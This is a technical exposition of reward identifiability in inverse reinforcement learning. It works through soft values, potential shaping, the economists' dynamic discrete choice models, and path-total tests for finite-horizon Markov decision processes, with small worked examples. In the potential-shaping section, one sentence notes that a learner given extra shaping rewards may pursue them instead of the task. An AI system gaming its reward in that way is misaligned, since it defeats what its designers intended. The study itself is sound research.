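# Linear-algebraic tests for strong identifiability of rewards in finite-horizon Markov decision processes

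## The question and the terms needed to state it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number for each situation and action, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives typical cases, including an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots. Before the problem had this name, Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and economists asked similar questions about utility in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability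 in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). In an early machine-learning treatment from 2000, quoted in the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell gave two reasons to infer the reward: to model how humans and animals learn, and to build an agent that does well in the same domain.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that goes from A to B. An observer cannot tell whether the agent likes B or dislikes A.

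An observer who only wants to copy the agent can ignore this, since any reward that reproduces the behaviour will do. But two such rewards can lead to completely different behaviour once the environment changes, as Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues point out in *Learning True Objectives* (2024). Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a forecaster who has learned only the old rules will forecast badly. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to predict its customers' behaviour in a new economic climate. If the customers' incentives stay the same, the bank can infer a reward from their past behaviour and work out their best response to the new conditions, provided that the past behaviour narrows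 the reward down far enough. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions, in its related work, separate research on how much is lost by using an arbitrary compatible reward in a new environment.

A reward is strongly identifiable if the agent's behaviour determines it up to a single additive constant. Whether this holds depends on the environment and can be checked using linear algebra.

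### An agent with a fixed number of decisions

A Markov decision process (MDP) has $n$ states, $m$ actions, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Each is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, regardless of earlier states and actions. A reward $r(s,a)$ gives the payoff for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

A small example is enough for most purposes. It has two places, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Moving always succeeds. The agent starts at A and makes two decisions, earning 1 for each decision at B and 0 for each at A.

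The number of decisions is the horizon $T$, here 2, and the decisions fall at times $0,\dots,T-1$. (Kim and colleagues number the last decision $T$, so their horizon $T$ means $T+1$ decisions.) A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the payoff at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$. There may also be a terminal reward $g(s)$, a payoff for the state in which the agent ends up after its last decision. The agent wants to maximise

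$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^T g(s_T)\Big].$$

A policy gives the probability $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ of each action $a$ at each time $t$ and state $s$. The policy can change over time even when the reward does not. In the example with $g=0$, an agent at A has a reason to move at time 0, because it will then make its second decision at B. It has no reason to move at time 1, because no further reward follows. A terminal reward of 1 at B would give it a reason to move then too.

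The observer is assumed to know the states, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$, $T$ and $g$, and to know the policy exactly. Exact knowledge of the policy is a strong assumption, because with a finite horizon the observer has to watch many separate runs to estimate the policy, whereas a single long run can suffice for an agent that never stops, as Cao and colleagues note. But the assumption isolates the question of interest, because more data cannot remove an ambiguity that remains when the policy is known exactly.

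### Why the agent has to be a little random

An agent that simply maximises the sum above reveals very little about its reward. If the reward is the same for every state and action (and $g$ is constant too), every policy is optimal, so that reward is consistent with any behaviour. Any behaviour can also be explained by a less trivial reward, which is a fixed positive amount whenever the agent takes the action it was seen to take, and zero otherwise. In the A and B example, the agent moves at time 0 whether a decision at B is worth 1, 1000 or 0.001. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can learn from a deterministic greedy policy which action has the highest expected value, but not how much lower the values of the other actions are.

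The standard remedy is to assume that the agent also values randomness in its own choices. The entropy of a choice, $\mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is zero when one action is certain and largest, at $\log m$, when all $m$ actions are equally likely. An entropy-regularised agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal H(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)+\gamma^T g(s_T)\Big]$$

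for some $\lambda>0$. Such an agent gives every action some positive probability, and better actions get more. The optimal policy is also unique, at least in the states the agent can reach, whereas the plain objective often has many maximisers. A constant reward now explains only one policy, the uniform one. Kim and colleagues complain that the constant-reward example has left a wrong impression in the field, namely that rewards are never identifiable, when it really concerns agents without the entropy term.

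This model can reasonably describe a person or an animal without assuming that they value entropy itself. Kang proves that it makes the same predictions as a model econometricians have used for decades, in which the agent maximises reward plus a private random shock to each option. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. So $\lambda$ can be read as the amount of noise in the agent's choices. The observer must know $\lambda$ to determine the scale of the reward, because doubling $r$, $g$ and $\lambda$ together leaves the policy unchanged. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) lists this trade-off between reward scale and noise scale among the limits of inference from behaviour.

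### Soft values

We can find the optimal policy by working backwards from the last decision. With one decision left, the agent chooses action probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a x_a+\lambda\mathcal H(q)$, where $x_a$ is the total value of action $a$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives $x_a-\lambda\log q_a-\lambda-\eta=0$. So $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{x_a/\lambda}$, and substituting this back gives the maximum value, $\lambda\log\sum_a e^{x_a/\lambda}$.

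The same step works at every earlier time, provided that $x_a$ includes what the agent can expect later. Let $V_t(s)$, the soft value, be the best expected reward plus entropy bonus obtainable from state $s$ at time $t$. Then $V_T=g$, and for $t=T-1,\dots,0$

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_{t+1}(s'),\qquad V_t(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)/\lambda},$$

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s))/\lambda}.$$

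Taking logarithms in the last formula gives the identity on which nearly everything else rests:

$$\lambda\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a]-V_t(s).$$

In the example, with $\lambda=\gamma=1$ and $g=0$, the last decision makes no difference to the agent, so it stays or moves with probability one half each. The soft values at time 1 are $V_1(A)=\log 2\approx0.693$ and $V_1(B)=1+\log2\approx1.693$. At time 0 the agent is at A, where staying is worth 0.693 and moving is worth 1.693. Hence $V_0(A)=\log(e^{0.693}+e^{1.693})\approx2.006$, and the agent moves with probability $e^{1.693-2.006}\approx0.731$, whereas an unregularised agent would move with certainty.

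The observer knows the left side of the identity and wants to recover $r$, but the two soft values on the right are also unknown. In Kang's reading, the observer can tell from behaviour which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from what is expected later. Cao and colleagues show that for any choice of $V_0,\dots,V_{T-1}$, with $V_T=g$, solving the identity for the reward at each time step gives a reward that produces the observed policy. This reward usually changes over time. If the observer may assume a time-homogeneous reward, one that depends on state and action but not on the time step, most of these solutions are ruled out, and the question is how many remain.

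### One constant always remains

At least one family of alternatives is always left. Add the same number $c$ to the reward of every state and action. Whatever the agent does, it makes $T$ decisions, and its total goes up by

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

or $cT$ if $\gamma=1$. Every policy gains equally, so the best one stays the best.

This resolves the example of the agent that goes from A to B. If "likes B" means a reward of 1 at B and 0 at A, and "dislikes A" means 0 at B and −1 at A, then the two rewards differ by exactly 1 everywhere. Both make the agent move with probability 0.731 at time 0. The soft value $V_0(A)$ is 2.006 under the first reward and 0.006 under the second, but the observer never sees soft values. The ambiguity also doesn't affect predictions in a new environment, as long as that environment has a fixed horizon too. *Learning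 Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that constant shifts are harmless only if something fixes the length of the episode. If the agent could quit early, a reward of −1 per decision would encourage it to quit, and a reward of +1 would encourage it to continue.

Since the constant cannot be recovered, the sensible goal is to determine the reward up to that constant. Kim and colleagues introduced the term *strongly identifiable* for an MDP in which any two rewards that give the same optimal policy differ by one constant over all state-action pairs. Their weaker notion, weak identifiability, compares only total rewards along whole trajectories. "The same policy" here means the same in every state that the agent can occupy at the time in question. Shehab and colleagues state this condition explicitly, because what a policy prescribes in a state the agent cannot reach has no effect on the objective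 and so carries no information. An MDP with both reachable and unreachable states is therefore not strongly identifiable, because the reward in an unreachable state can take any value without changing the policy in the reachable ones.

### Rank and null space

The simplest possible case already has the structure of the general one. An agent in a single state makes a single choice among three actions, with $\lambda=1$ and $g=0$, and the observer finds that it chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The identity reads $\log\pi(a_i)=r_i-V_0$. Subtracting one action's equation from another's removes the unknown $V_0$ and leaves $r_1-r_2=\log(0.5/0.3)\approx0.51$ and $r_2-r_3=\log(0.3/0.2)\approx0.41$, or in matrix form

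$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}r_1\\r_2\\r_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.51\\0.41\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Here it is 2. Comparing the first action with the third would add the row $(1,0,-1)$, but that row is the sum of the two already there, and its right side, $\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.92$, is the sum of their right sides. The rank therefore stays at 2, and the observer learns nothing new.

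The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it sends to zero. This matrix sends $(k_1,k_2,k_3)$ to zero exactly when $k_1=k_2$ and $k_2=k_3$, so its null space consists of the constant vectors $(c,c,c)$ and has dimension 1. The rank and null-space dimension of a matrix add up to its number of columns, here $2+1=3$.

If $r$ solves the equations, then the solutions are exactly the vectors $r+k$ with $k$ in the null space. For example, $(0.92,0.41,0)$ and $(1.92,1.41,1)$ both fit the data, and they differ by a constant. A one-state, one-decision problem is strongly identifiable because its null space contains only constants. With more states and decisions the equations get longer, but the question is still whether the null space contains anything else.

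### Which changes leave the policy alone

Let $k(s,a)$ be a change to the reward, so that the new reward is $r+k$. Call $k$ policy-preserving if $r$ and $r+k$ have the same optimal policy. The tests for strong identifiability rest on one fact about such changes: *$k$ is policy-preserving exactly when, from each start state, every policy collects the same expected discounted total of $k$.*

One direction is immediate. Replacing $r$ by $r+k$ adds $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t k(s_t,a_t)\big]$ to the agent's objective. If this term is the same for all policies, the objective changes by a constant and its maximiser stays the same. The constant may depend on the start state, since the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

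For the other direction, suppose that $r$ and $r+k$ have the same optimal policy. Let $V_t$ and $\hat V_t$ be their soft values, and write $D_t=\hat V_t-V_t$. The identity holds for both rewards with the same left side, so subtracting one version from the other gives

$$k(s,a)=D_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a].$$

This is true at every state that the optimal policy can reach at time $t$. Because that policy gives every action positive probability, those are all the states that any policy can reach. Now let the agent follow any policy it likes, and add up the discounted values of $k$ along the way. For two decisions the expected total is

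$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_0(s_0)-\gamma D_1(s_1)+\gamma D_1(s_1)-\gamma^2D_2(s_2)\big]=D_0(s_0)-\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[D_2(s_2)].$$

The middle terms cancel, and with $T$ decisions the sum telescopes to $D_0(s_0)-\gamma^T\mathbb{E}[D_T(s_T)]$. Both rewards share the terminal reward $g$, so $D_T=g-g=0$. The total is therefore $D_0(s_0)$, which depends on the start state but not on the agent's actions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a much more general version by the same two steps, allowing infinite state and action spaces and rewards that vary over time. Their setting has no terminal reward, but adding a known one makes no difference because it cancels. A change of the form $D_t-\gamma\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}]$ is an instance of potential shaping, a construction from the 1990s. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare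 potential shaping to a conservative force field, where the energy needed for a journey depends on its end points, not the route. In their infinite-horizon setting, the end-point term fades through discounting. With a finite horizon it would not fade, but the known terminal reward removes it.

The word "expected" matters when the environment is random. Kim and colleagues consider an MDP in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. Adding a bonus of 10 to one state raises the return of trajectories that visit it, but no policy can affect how often the agent gets there, so the bonus is policy-preserving and the observer cannot detect it.

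The criterion involves $k$, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$, $T$ and the start states, but not $r$, $g$ or $\lambda$, so an observer can find out whether an environment is strongly identifiable before watching anyone act in it. The condition is also linear in $k$, because requiring two policies to collect equal totals gives one linear equation in the $mn$ numbers $k(s,a)$. The policy-preserving changes are therefore the null space of a matrix. This null space always contains the constants, and the MDP is strongly identifiable when the null space contains nothing else, which means the matrix has rank $mn-1$.

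For the A and B example with $\gamma=1$, there are four possible paths. Staying twice collects $2k(A,\text{stay})$, and staying then moving collects $k(A,\text{stay})+k(A,\text{move})$. An agent that moves first collects $k(A,\text{move})$ plus either $k(B,\text{stay})$ or $k(B,\text{move})$. Setting each total equal to the next gives three equations, whose coefficients, in the order (A, stay), (A, move), (B, stay), (B, move), are

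$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\1&0&-1&0\\0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is 3, which is $mn-1$, so two decisions are enough for strong identifiability. The observer can work out the reward from the policy. The even split at time 1 shows that staying and moving have the same reward within each place, and the log-odds at time 0, $\log(0.731/0.269)\approx1$, show that the reward for a decision at B is 1 higher than for a decision at A.

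If the option of staying is removed, both actions at A lead to B and both actions at B lead to A, so every path makes one decision at A and one at B. The equations now require only that the two actions at each state have equal $k$. The rank drops to 2 and the null space has dimension 2. Besides the constants, the null space contains the change that adds 1 at A and subtracts 1 at B, which sums to zero on every path. An agent with no preferences ($r=0$) and an agent with a reward of 1 at A and −1 at B therefore behave identically in this environment, choosing evenly between the two actions at each step. If the option of staying is then restored, the indifferent agent stays at A at time 0 with probability 0.5, and the other agent does so with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)\approx0.88$.

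## Why one policy fits many rewards: results up to mid-2021

Before anyone had a test for finite horizons, machine-learning researchers and economists had each found that behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward, and had worked out how much ambiguity remains. Most of their results concern infinite horizons. If $\gamma<1$, the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ and the soft value $V(s)$ then do not depend on time, because the remaining horizon is the same at every step.

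### Optimal behaviour gives only inequalities

Russell (1998) presented the problem to machine-learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward is attractive because it describes preferences compactly and can carry over to another agent, even one whose environment has some extra states. But as Cao and colleagues note, Russell had already observed that the problem is ill-posed, meaning the data do not single out one answer.

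Two years later Ng and Russell described the whole set of answers in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state. A deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal, for an agent without the entropy term, exactly when every action $a$ satisfies

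$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities under the policy $\pi$ and under action $a$. The vector $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the expected discounted total reward from each state when the agent follows $\pi$ forever. So the condition requires that, from every state, the policy lead to next states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action.

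In an example with two rooms, the actions stay and move, and discount factor $\gamma=0.5$, an observer sees the agent leave room 1 at once and then stay in room 2. If the rooms have rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, this policy is worth $R_1+R_2$ from room 1 and $2R_2$ from room 2, and it is optimal exactly when $R_2\ge R_1$. Half of the plane of possible rewards therefore fits the observed behavior, including $(0,1)$, $(0.4,0.6)$ and $(0,0)$. Ng and Russell proposed using a linear program to choose the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, that reward is $(0,1)$. But the bounds mostly determine this choice, since an agent with reward $(0.4,0.6)$ behaves identically.

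Amin and Singh treat the ambiguities of scale, added constants and constant rewards as harmless, but what they call experimental unidentifiability is more serious. Suppose there are three rooms with doors between all of them, and the agent always goes to room 3 and stays there. Room 3 must be at least as good as the others, but the observer learns nothing about how room 1 compares with room 2. An experimenter can find out by locking room 3. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of such experiments.

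The entropy term, which removes most of the harmless ambiguities, does not remove experimental unidentifiability.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a large family of policy-preserving reward changes in 1999 while working on the forward problem. People who train reinforcement learners often add extra rewards to encourage progress, but a learner may then pursue these instead of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this never happens when the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. (They used the opposite sign, which makes no difference because $\Phi$ is arbitrary.) For a reward $r(s,a)$, the change is $\Phi(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$.

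In the two rooms, let $\Phi$ be 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2. The change then adds 0.5 for staying in room 1, 1 for moving from room 1 to room 2, 0 for staying in room 2 and −0.5 for moving from room 2 to room 1. An agent that starts in room 1 and stays there forever collects an extra $0.5(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)=1$. If it moves at once and then stays in room 2, it collects an extra 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards. If it goes back and forth forever, it collects an extra $1-0.25+0.25-0.0625+\dots=1$. Every path from room 2 collects an extra 0. The added total depends only on the starting room, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

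This guarantee helps a designer, but it also means that an observer cannot rule out any of these rewards. It holds whatever the transition probabilities. In a particular environment, many other changes, such as a larger reward for an option the agent already prefers, may also leave the policy the same if the agent has no entropy term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised the full set of such changes for each task.

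### The same problem in economics

Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to simulate how policies affect schooling, retirement or fertility. These are the random-shock models whose predictions, with Gumbel shocks, match those of the entropy-regularised agent. The two fields had some contact, as *Learning agents for uncertain environments (extended abstract)* cites work by the economists Rust and Sargent.

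Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, showed that these models are not identified in general. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, summarise his finding as showing that a broad class of changes to utility leaves the solution unchanged. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then showed that in a two-period model an observer has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. For each choice of these, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data, so an observer cannot use the data to decide between the choices.

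With Gumbel shocks the reason is easy to see. Let $K$ be the reference action. The log-odds of the choices reveal $Q(s,a)-Q(s,K)$, the gap in total value between any action and $K$. The soft value is $V(s)=Q(s,K)-\lambda\log\pi(K\mid s)$, so

$$V(s)=r(s,K)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,K]-\lambda\log\pi(K\mid s).$$

If the observer knows the reward $r(s,K)$ of action $K$ in all $n$ states, this gives $n$ linear equations for the $n$ soft values, which then determine the rewards of the other actions. Otherwise, one number per state remains unknown.

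Arcidiacono and Miller give a formula for what happens when an economist fills in those numbers. Suppose the true reward vector for action $j$ is $r_j$, and the economist sets the reference rewards to $c$ in place of the true $r_K$. On an infinite horizon the reward that fits becomes

$$r_j+(c-r_K)+\gamma(P_K-P_j)\Phi,\qquad \Phi=(I-\gamma P_K)^{-1}(c-r_K).$$

The definition of $\Phi$ implies $c-r_K=\Phi-\gamma P_K\Phi$. Substituting this cancels the $P_K$ terms and leaves $r_j+\Phi-\gamma P_j\Phi$, which is $r_j$ with potential shaping. The part of the reward that economists cannot recover from behaviour is therefore the same as the shaping term that designers can add without changing the optimal policy.

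Arcidiacono and Miller mention that empirical work commonly sets the reference rewards to zero everywhere. This can lead to wrong predictions when the discount factor changes. Suppose a person in the two rooms has $\lambda=1$ and the rewards computed above, which are 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving in room 1, and 0 for staying and −0.5 for moving in room 2. These are a shaped version of zero reward, so the person chooses evenly in both rooms. An economist who sets the reward for staying to zero gets $\Phi=(-1,0)$ from the formula and estimates that every reward is zero. This estimate reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly. But if the person stopped caring about the future ($\gamma=0$), they would leave room 1 with probability $e^{1}/(e^{0.5}+e^{1})\approx0.62$, while the economist would still predict 0.5.

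Behaviour can still identify some differences in value between whole plans, and it does so much more easily than it identifies the payoff of any single step. Magnac and Thesmar show that, given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data determine the gap between two plans. One is to take some action now, the reference action next, and then act optimally. The other is to take the reference action twice and then act optimally. In room 1, with staying as the reference action, moving and then staying is worth about 1.35 to the person above, as is staying twice. For a truly indifferent person, both plans are worth about 0.35, so the gap is zero in both cases.

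### Maximum-entropy models

Machine learning researchers later adopted models of random choice, partly to deal with another ambiguity. An observer may learn from demonstrations how much time a driver spends on motorways or in heavy traffic, but many patterns of driving produce the same totals. In 2008, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, applied the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random distribution over paths that matches the totals. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{\text{total reward}}$.

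Cao and colleagues read this formula as a tacit assumption that the demonstrator is myopic, choosing actions in proportion to $e^{r(s,a)}$ and ignoring what follows. That reading seems too strong for deterministic problems with a fixed number of decisions. In the A and B example, the agent's four paths have totals 0, 0, 1 and 1, so under the formula it moves at the first step with probability $2e/(2+2e)\approx0.731$. A myopic agent would move with probability 0.5. The forward-looking agent matches the formula because the soft values of the intermediate states cancel along the path, as the potentials do in shaping.

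The cancellation fails when transitions are random. An agent chooses an action using the *expected* value of the next state but then lands in a particular state, and the path formula leaves out the difference between that state's value and the expected value. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) dealt with this in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* by letting each choice depend only on what the agent has learned so far. Ziebart (2010) developed the idea at length in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and it leads to the soft values and action probabilities of the entropy-regularised agent. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL.

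The principle selects a unique distribution over behaviour, but two rewards that differ by potential shaping lead to the same distribution, so it doesn't determine a unique reward.

### One reward for every value function

The first preprint by Cao and colleagues, from June 2021, settles exactly which rewards fit on an infinite horizon. Their Theorem 1 starts from any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward then has $\pi$ as its optimal policy and $v$ as its soft value:

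$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]+v(s).$$

There cannot be more than one, because this is just the identity for $\lambda\log\pi$ solved for $r$. The part that needs proof is that an agent with this reward really has soft value $v$, and not some other function $V$. Put the reward into the equation $V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$ and write $h=(V-v)/\lambda$ for the possible discrepancy. The result is

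$$e^{h(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a]\big).$$

The right side is an average of numbers between $e^{\gamma\min h}$ and $e^{\gamma\max h}$. At the states where $h$ is smallest and largest, this gives $\min h\ge\gamma\min h$ and $\max h\le\gamma\max h$. Since $\gamma<1$, it follows that $\min h\ge 0$ and $\max h\le 0$, so $h=0$ everywhere and $V=v$. The formula for the optimal policy then gives $\pi$.

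The two-room example with $\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and a uniform policy illustrates the theorem. Since $\log\pi=-\log2\approx-0.693$ for each action in both rooms, choosing $v=(0,0)$ makes every reward −0.693. Choosing $v=(1,0)$ adds 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 to these rewards, which is the same shaping change as before.

| Room and action | Reward for v = (0,0) | Reward for v = (1,0) | Discounted value of next room, v = (1,0) | Total, v = (1,0) |
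|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | −0.693 | −0.193 | 0.5 | 0.307 |
| 1, move | −0.693 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 |
| 2, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 2, move | −0.693 | −1.193 | 0.5 | −0.693 |

Under the first reward, all future values are zero, so the totals equal the rewards and the agent is indifferent. Under the second reward, the two totals agree within each room, so the agent again chooses evenly. The soft values also match those stated earlier, with $\log(2e^{0.307})=1$ in room 1 and $\log(2e^{-0.693})=0$ in room 2.

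Counting dimensions gives the same answer. The reward has $nm$ unknown entries. The policy supplies $n(m-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $nm-n(m-1)=n$ numbers free, one for each value $v(s)$. In the two-room example there are 4 unknowns, 2 observed values and 2 free numbers. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 unknowns, 300 observed values and 100 free numbers. Adding actions doesn't reduce the number of free values, because each new action adds $n$ unknowns and $n$ observed values.

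For an entropy-regularised agent, any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by $w(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a]$, where $w$ is the difference between their value functions, so potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. This leaves $n$ free dimensions, one for each state. One of them only adds a constant to the reward, which is harmless, but any non-constant $w$ changes the reward by more than a constant. If the change equalled a constant $c(1-\gamma)$ for every state and action, then $w-c$ would equal $\gamma$ times its own expected next value, and since $\gamma<1$, $w-c$ would have to be zero. An environment with two or more states is therefore never strongly identifiable from a single agent on an infinite horizon.

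Setting $v=0$ also shows why the observer needs to know the discount factor. It gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which doesn't depend on $\gamma$ and so explains the policy equally well for every $\gamma$, including zero. Economists knew a version of this too. Magnac and Thesmar cite a 1993 proof by Manski that any dynamic model has a static equivalent, and *Identifying the Discount Factor* traces the result to Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar. If the observer knows the discount factors, however, two agents who share a reward but discount differently can reveal more about that reward than one agent does.

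### A deadline alone does not help

With a finite horizon, the observer can work backward from the terminal reward $g$, which is known. However, Magnac and Thesmar found that a terminal date is far from enough to identify the utilities. Their model includes time as a state variable, so utility may change from period to period, and the observer would still have to know the reference preferences in every period.

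Any choice of soft values $v_0,\dots,v_{T-1}$, with $v_T=g$, still gives a time-varying reward that fits the policy, by the formula of Theorem 1 with $v_t(s)$ in place of $v(s)$ and $v_{t+1}(s')$ in place of $v(s')$. If the agent can occupy every state at every time, there are $Tnm$ unknowns and $Tn(m-1)$ observed values, so $Tn$ numbers remain free, $n$ for each decision. With 100 decisions in the two rooms, the observer has 200 values from which to infer 400 rewards.

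An example with two decisions shows how an agent can prefer one room without its policy revealing the preference. We keep $\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and a uniform policy, set $g=0$, let the agent start in either room, and choose $v_0=(0,0)$ and $v_1=(1,0)$. At time 1, both actions pay 0.307 in room 1 and −0.693 in room 2, so the agent would much rather be in room 1. At time 0, the two actions that lead to room 1 pay −1.193 and the two that lead to room 2 pay −0.693. This difference of 0.5 exactly cancels the discounted advantage of room 1, so the agent chooses evenly. An agent that receives −0.693 for every action at both times follows the same policy.

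Kim and colleagues wrote in 2021 that little was known about which MDPs have identifiable rewards, or whether any such MDPs exist. The example suggests looking at rewards that don't change over time. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is the same at both times. At time 1 it equals $-\log2+v_1(s)$, which doesn't depend on the action. At time 0 it equals $-\log2+v_0(s)-0.5\,\mathbb{E}[v_1(s')\mid s,a]$, which therefore can't depend on the action either. Since staying and moving lead to different rooms, $v_1$ must be equal in the two rooms, and only constant rewards remain.

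## Deterministic problems: counting visits along paths (Kim and colleagues, 2021)

The last example worked because the same reward had to explain the agent's choices at two different times. Kim and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2021) determined which environments make this enough for strong identifiability. They assume a time-homogeneous reward and no terminal reward. Their main results also assume deterministic transitions, where each action in each state always leads to the same next state.

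Kim and colleagues split the inference into two steps. The observer first uses the policy to recover the total reward of every path the agent could take, up to a constant for each start state, and then tries to work out the reward for each decision from these totals. The problem is weakly identifiable if the first step succeeds. Strong identifiability requires the second step to succeed as well.

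### From behaviour to path totals

In a deterministic environment with one start state, the observer can always recover the path totals. Take $\lambda=\gamma=1$ and $g=0$. The probability that the agent follows a path $\tau$ is the product of its choice probabilities along the way, so the identity for $\log\pi_t$ gives

$$\log p(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-V_t(s_t)\big]=r(\tau)-V_0(s_0),$$

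where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of the path. The intermediate soft values cancel, which leaves the path formula of the maximum-entropy models, $p(\tau)=e^{r(\tau)}/Z$, with $Z=e^{V_0(s_0)}$. Two rewards that produce the same policy also produce the same $p(\tau)$, so their totals differ by the same amount on every path, which is what weak identifiability requires.

In the A and B example, where A is room 1 and B is room 2, $Z=2+2e\approx7.44$ and the four paths have probabilities 0.134, 0.134, 0.366 and 0.366. The observer computes $\log(0.366/0.134)\approx1$ and learns that two of the paths give 1 more unit of reward than the other two.

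When $\gamma<1$, this set-up differs slightly from that of Kim and colleagues, who discount the reward but not the entropy term. Under their objective, $p(\tau)$ is still proportional to the exponential of the discounted total reward. This no longer holds if the agent discounts both terms, but the observer can still recover the totals, because multiplying the identity at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and summing over $t$ gives $\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)=r(\tau)-V_0(s_0)$. If there are several start states, the same calculation works from each one.

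### Why random transitions are different

In random environments, an optimal agent does not always produce the distribution given by multiplying $e^{r(\tau)}$ in the formula by the transition probabilities along the path. Kim and colleagues call the belief that it always does a common misconception. Their counterexample is the environment described earlier, with uniformly random transitions and a bonus of 10 in one state.

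Suppose there are two rooms, the agent starts in room 1 and makes two decisions, and the bonus is in room 2. Whatever the agent does, it makes its second decision in room 2 with probability 0.5. The extended formula instead gives a probability of $e^{10}/(1+e^{10})\approx0.99995$, as if the agent could influence which room it moves to.

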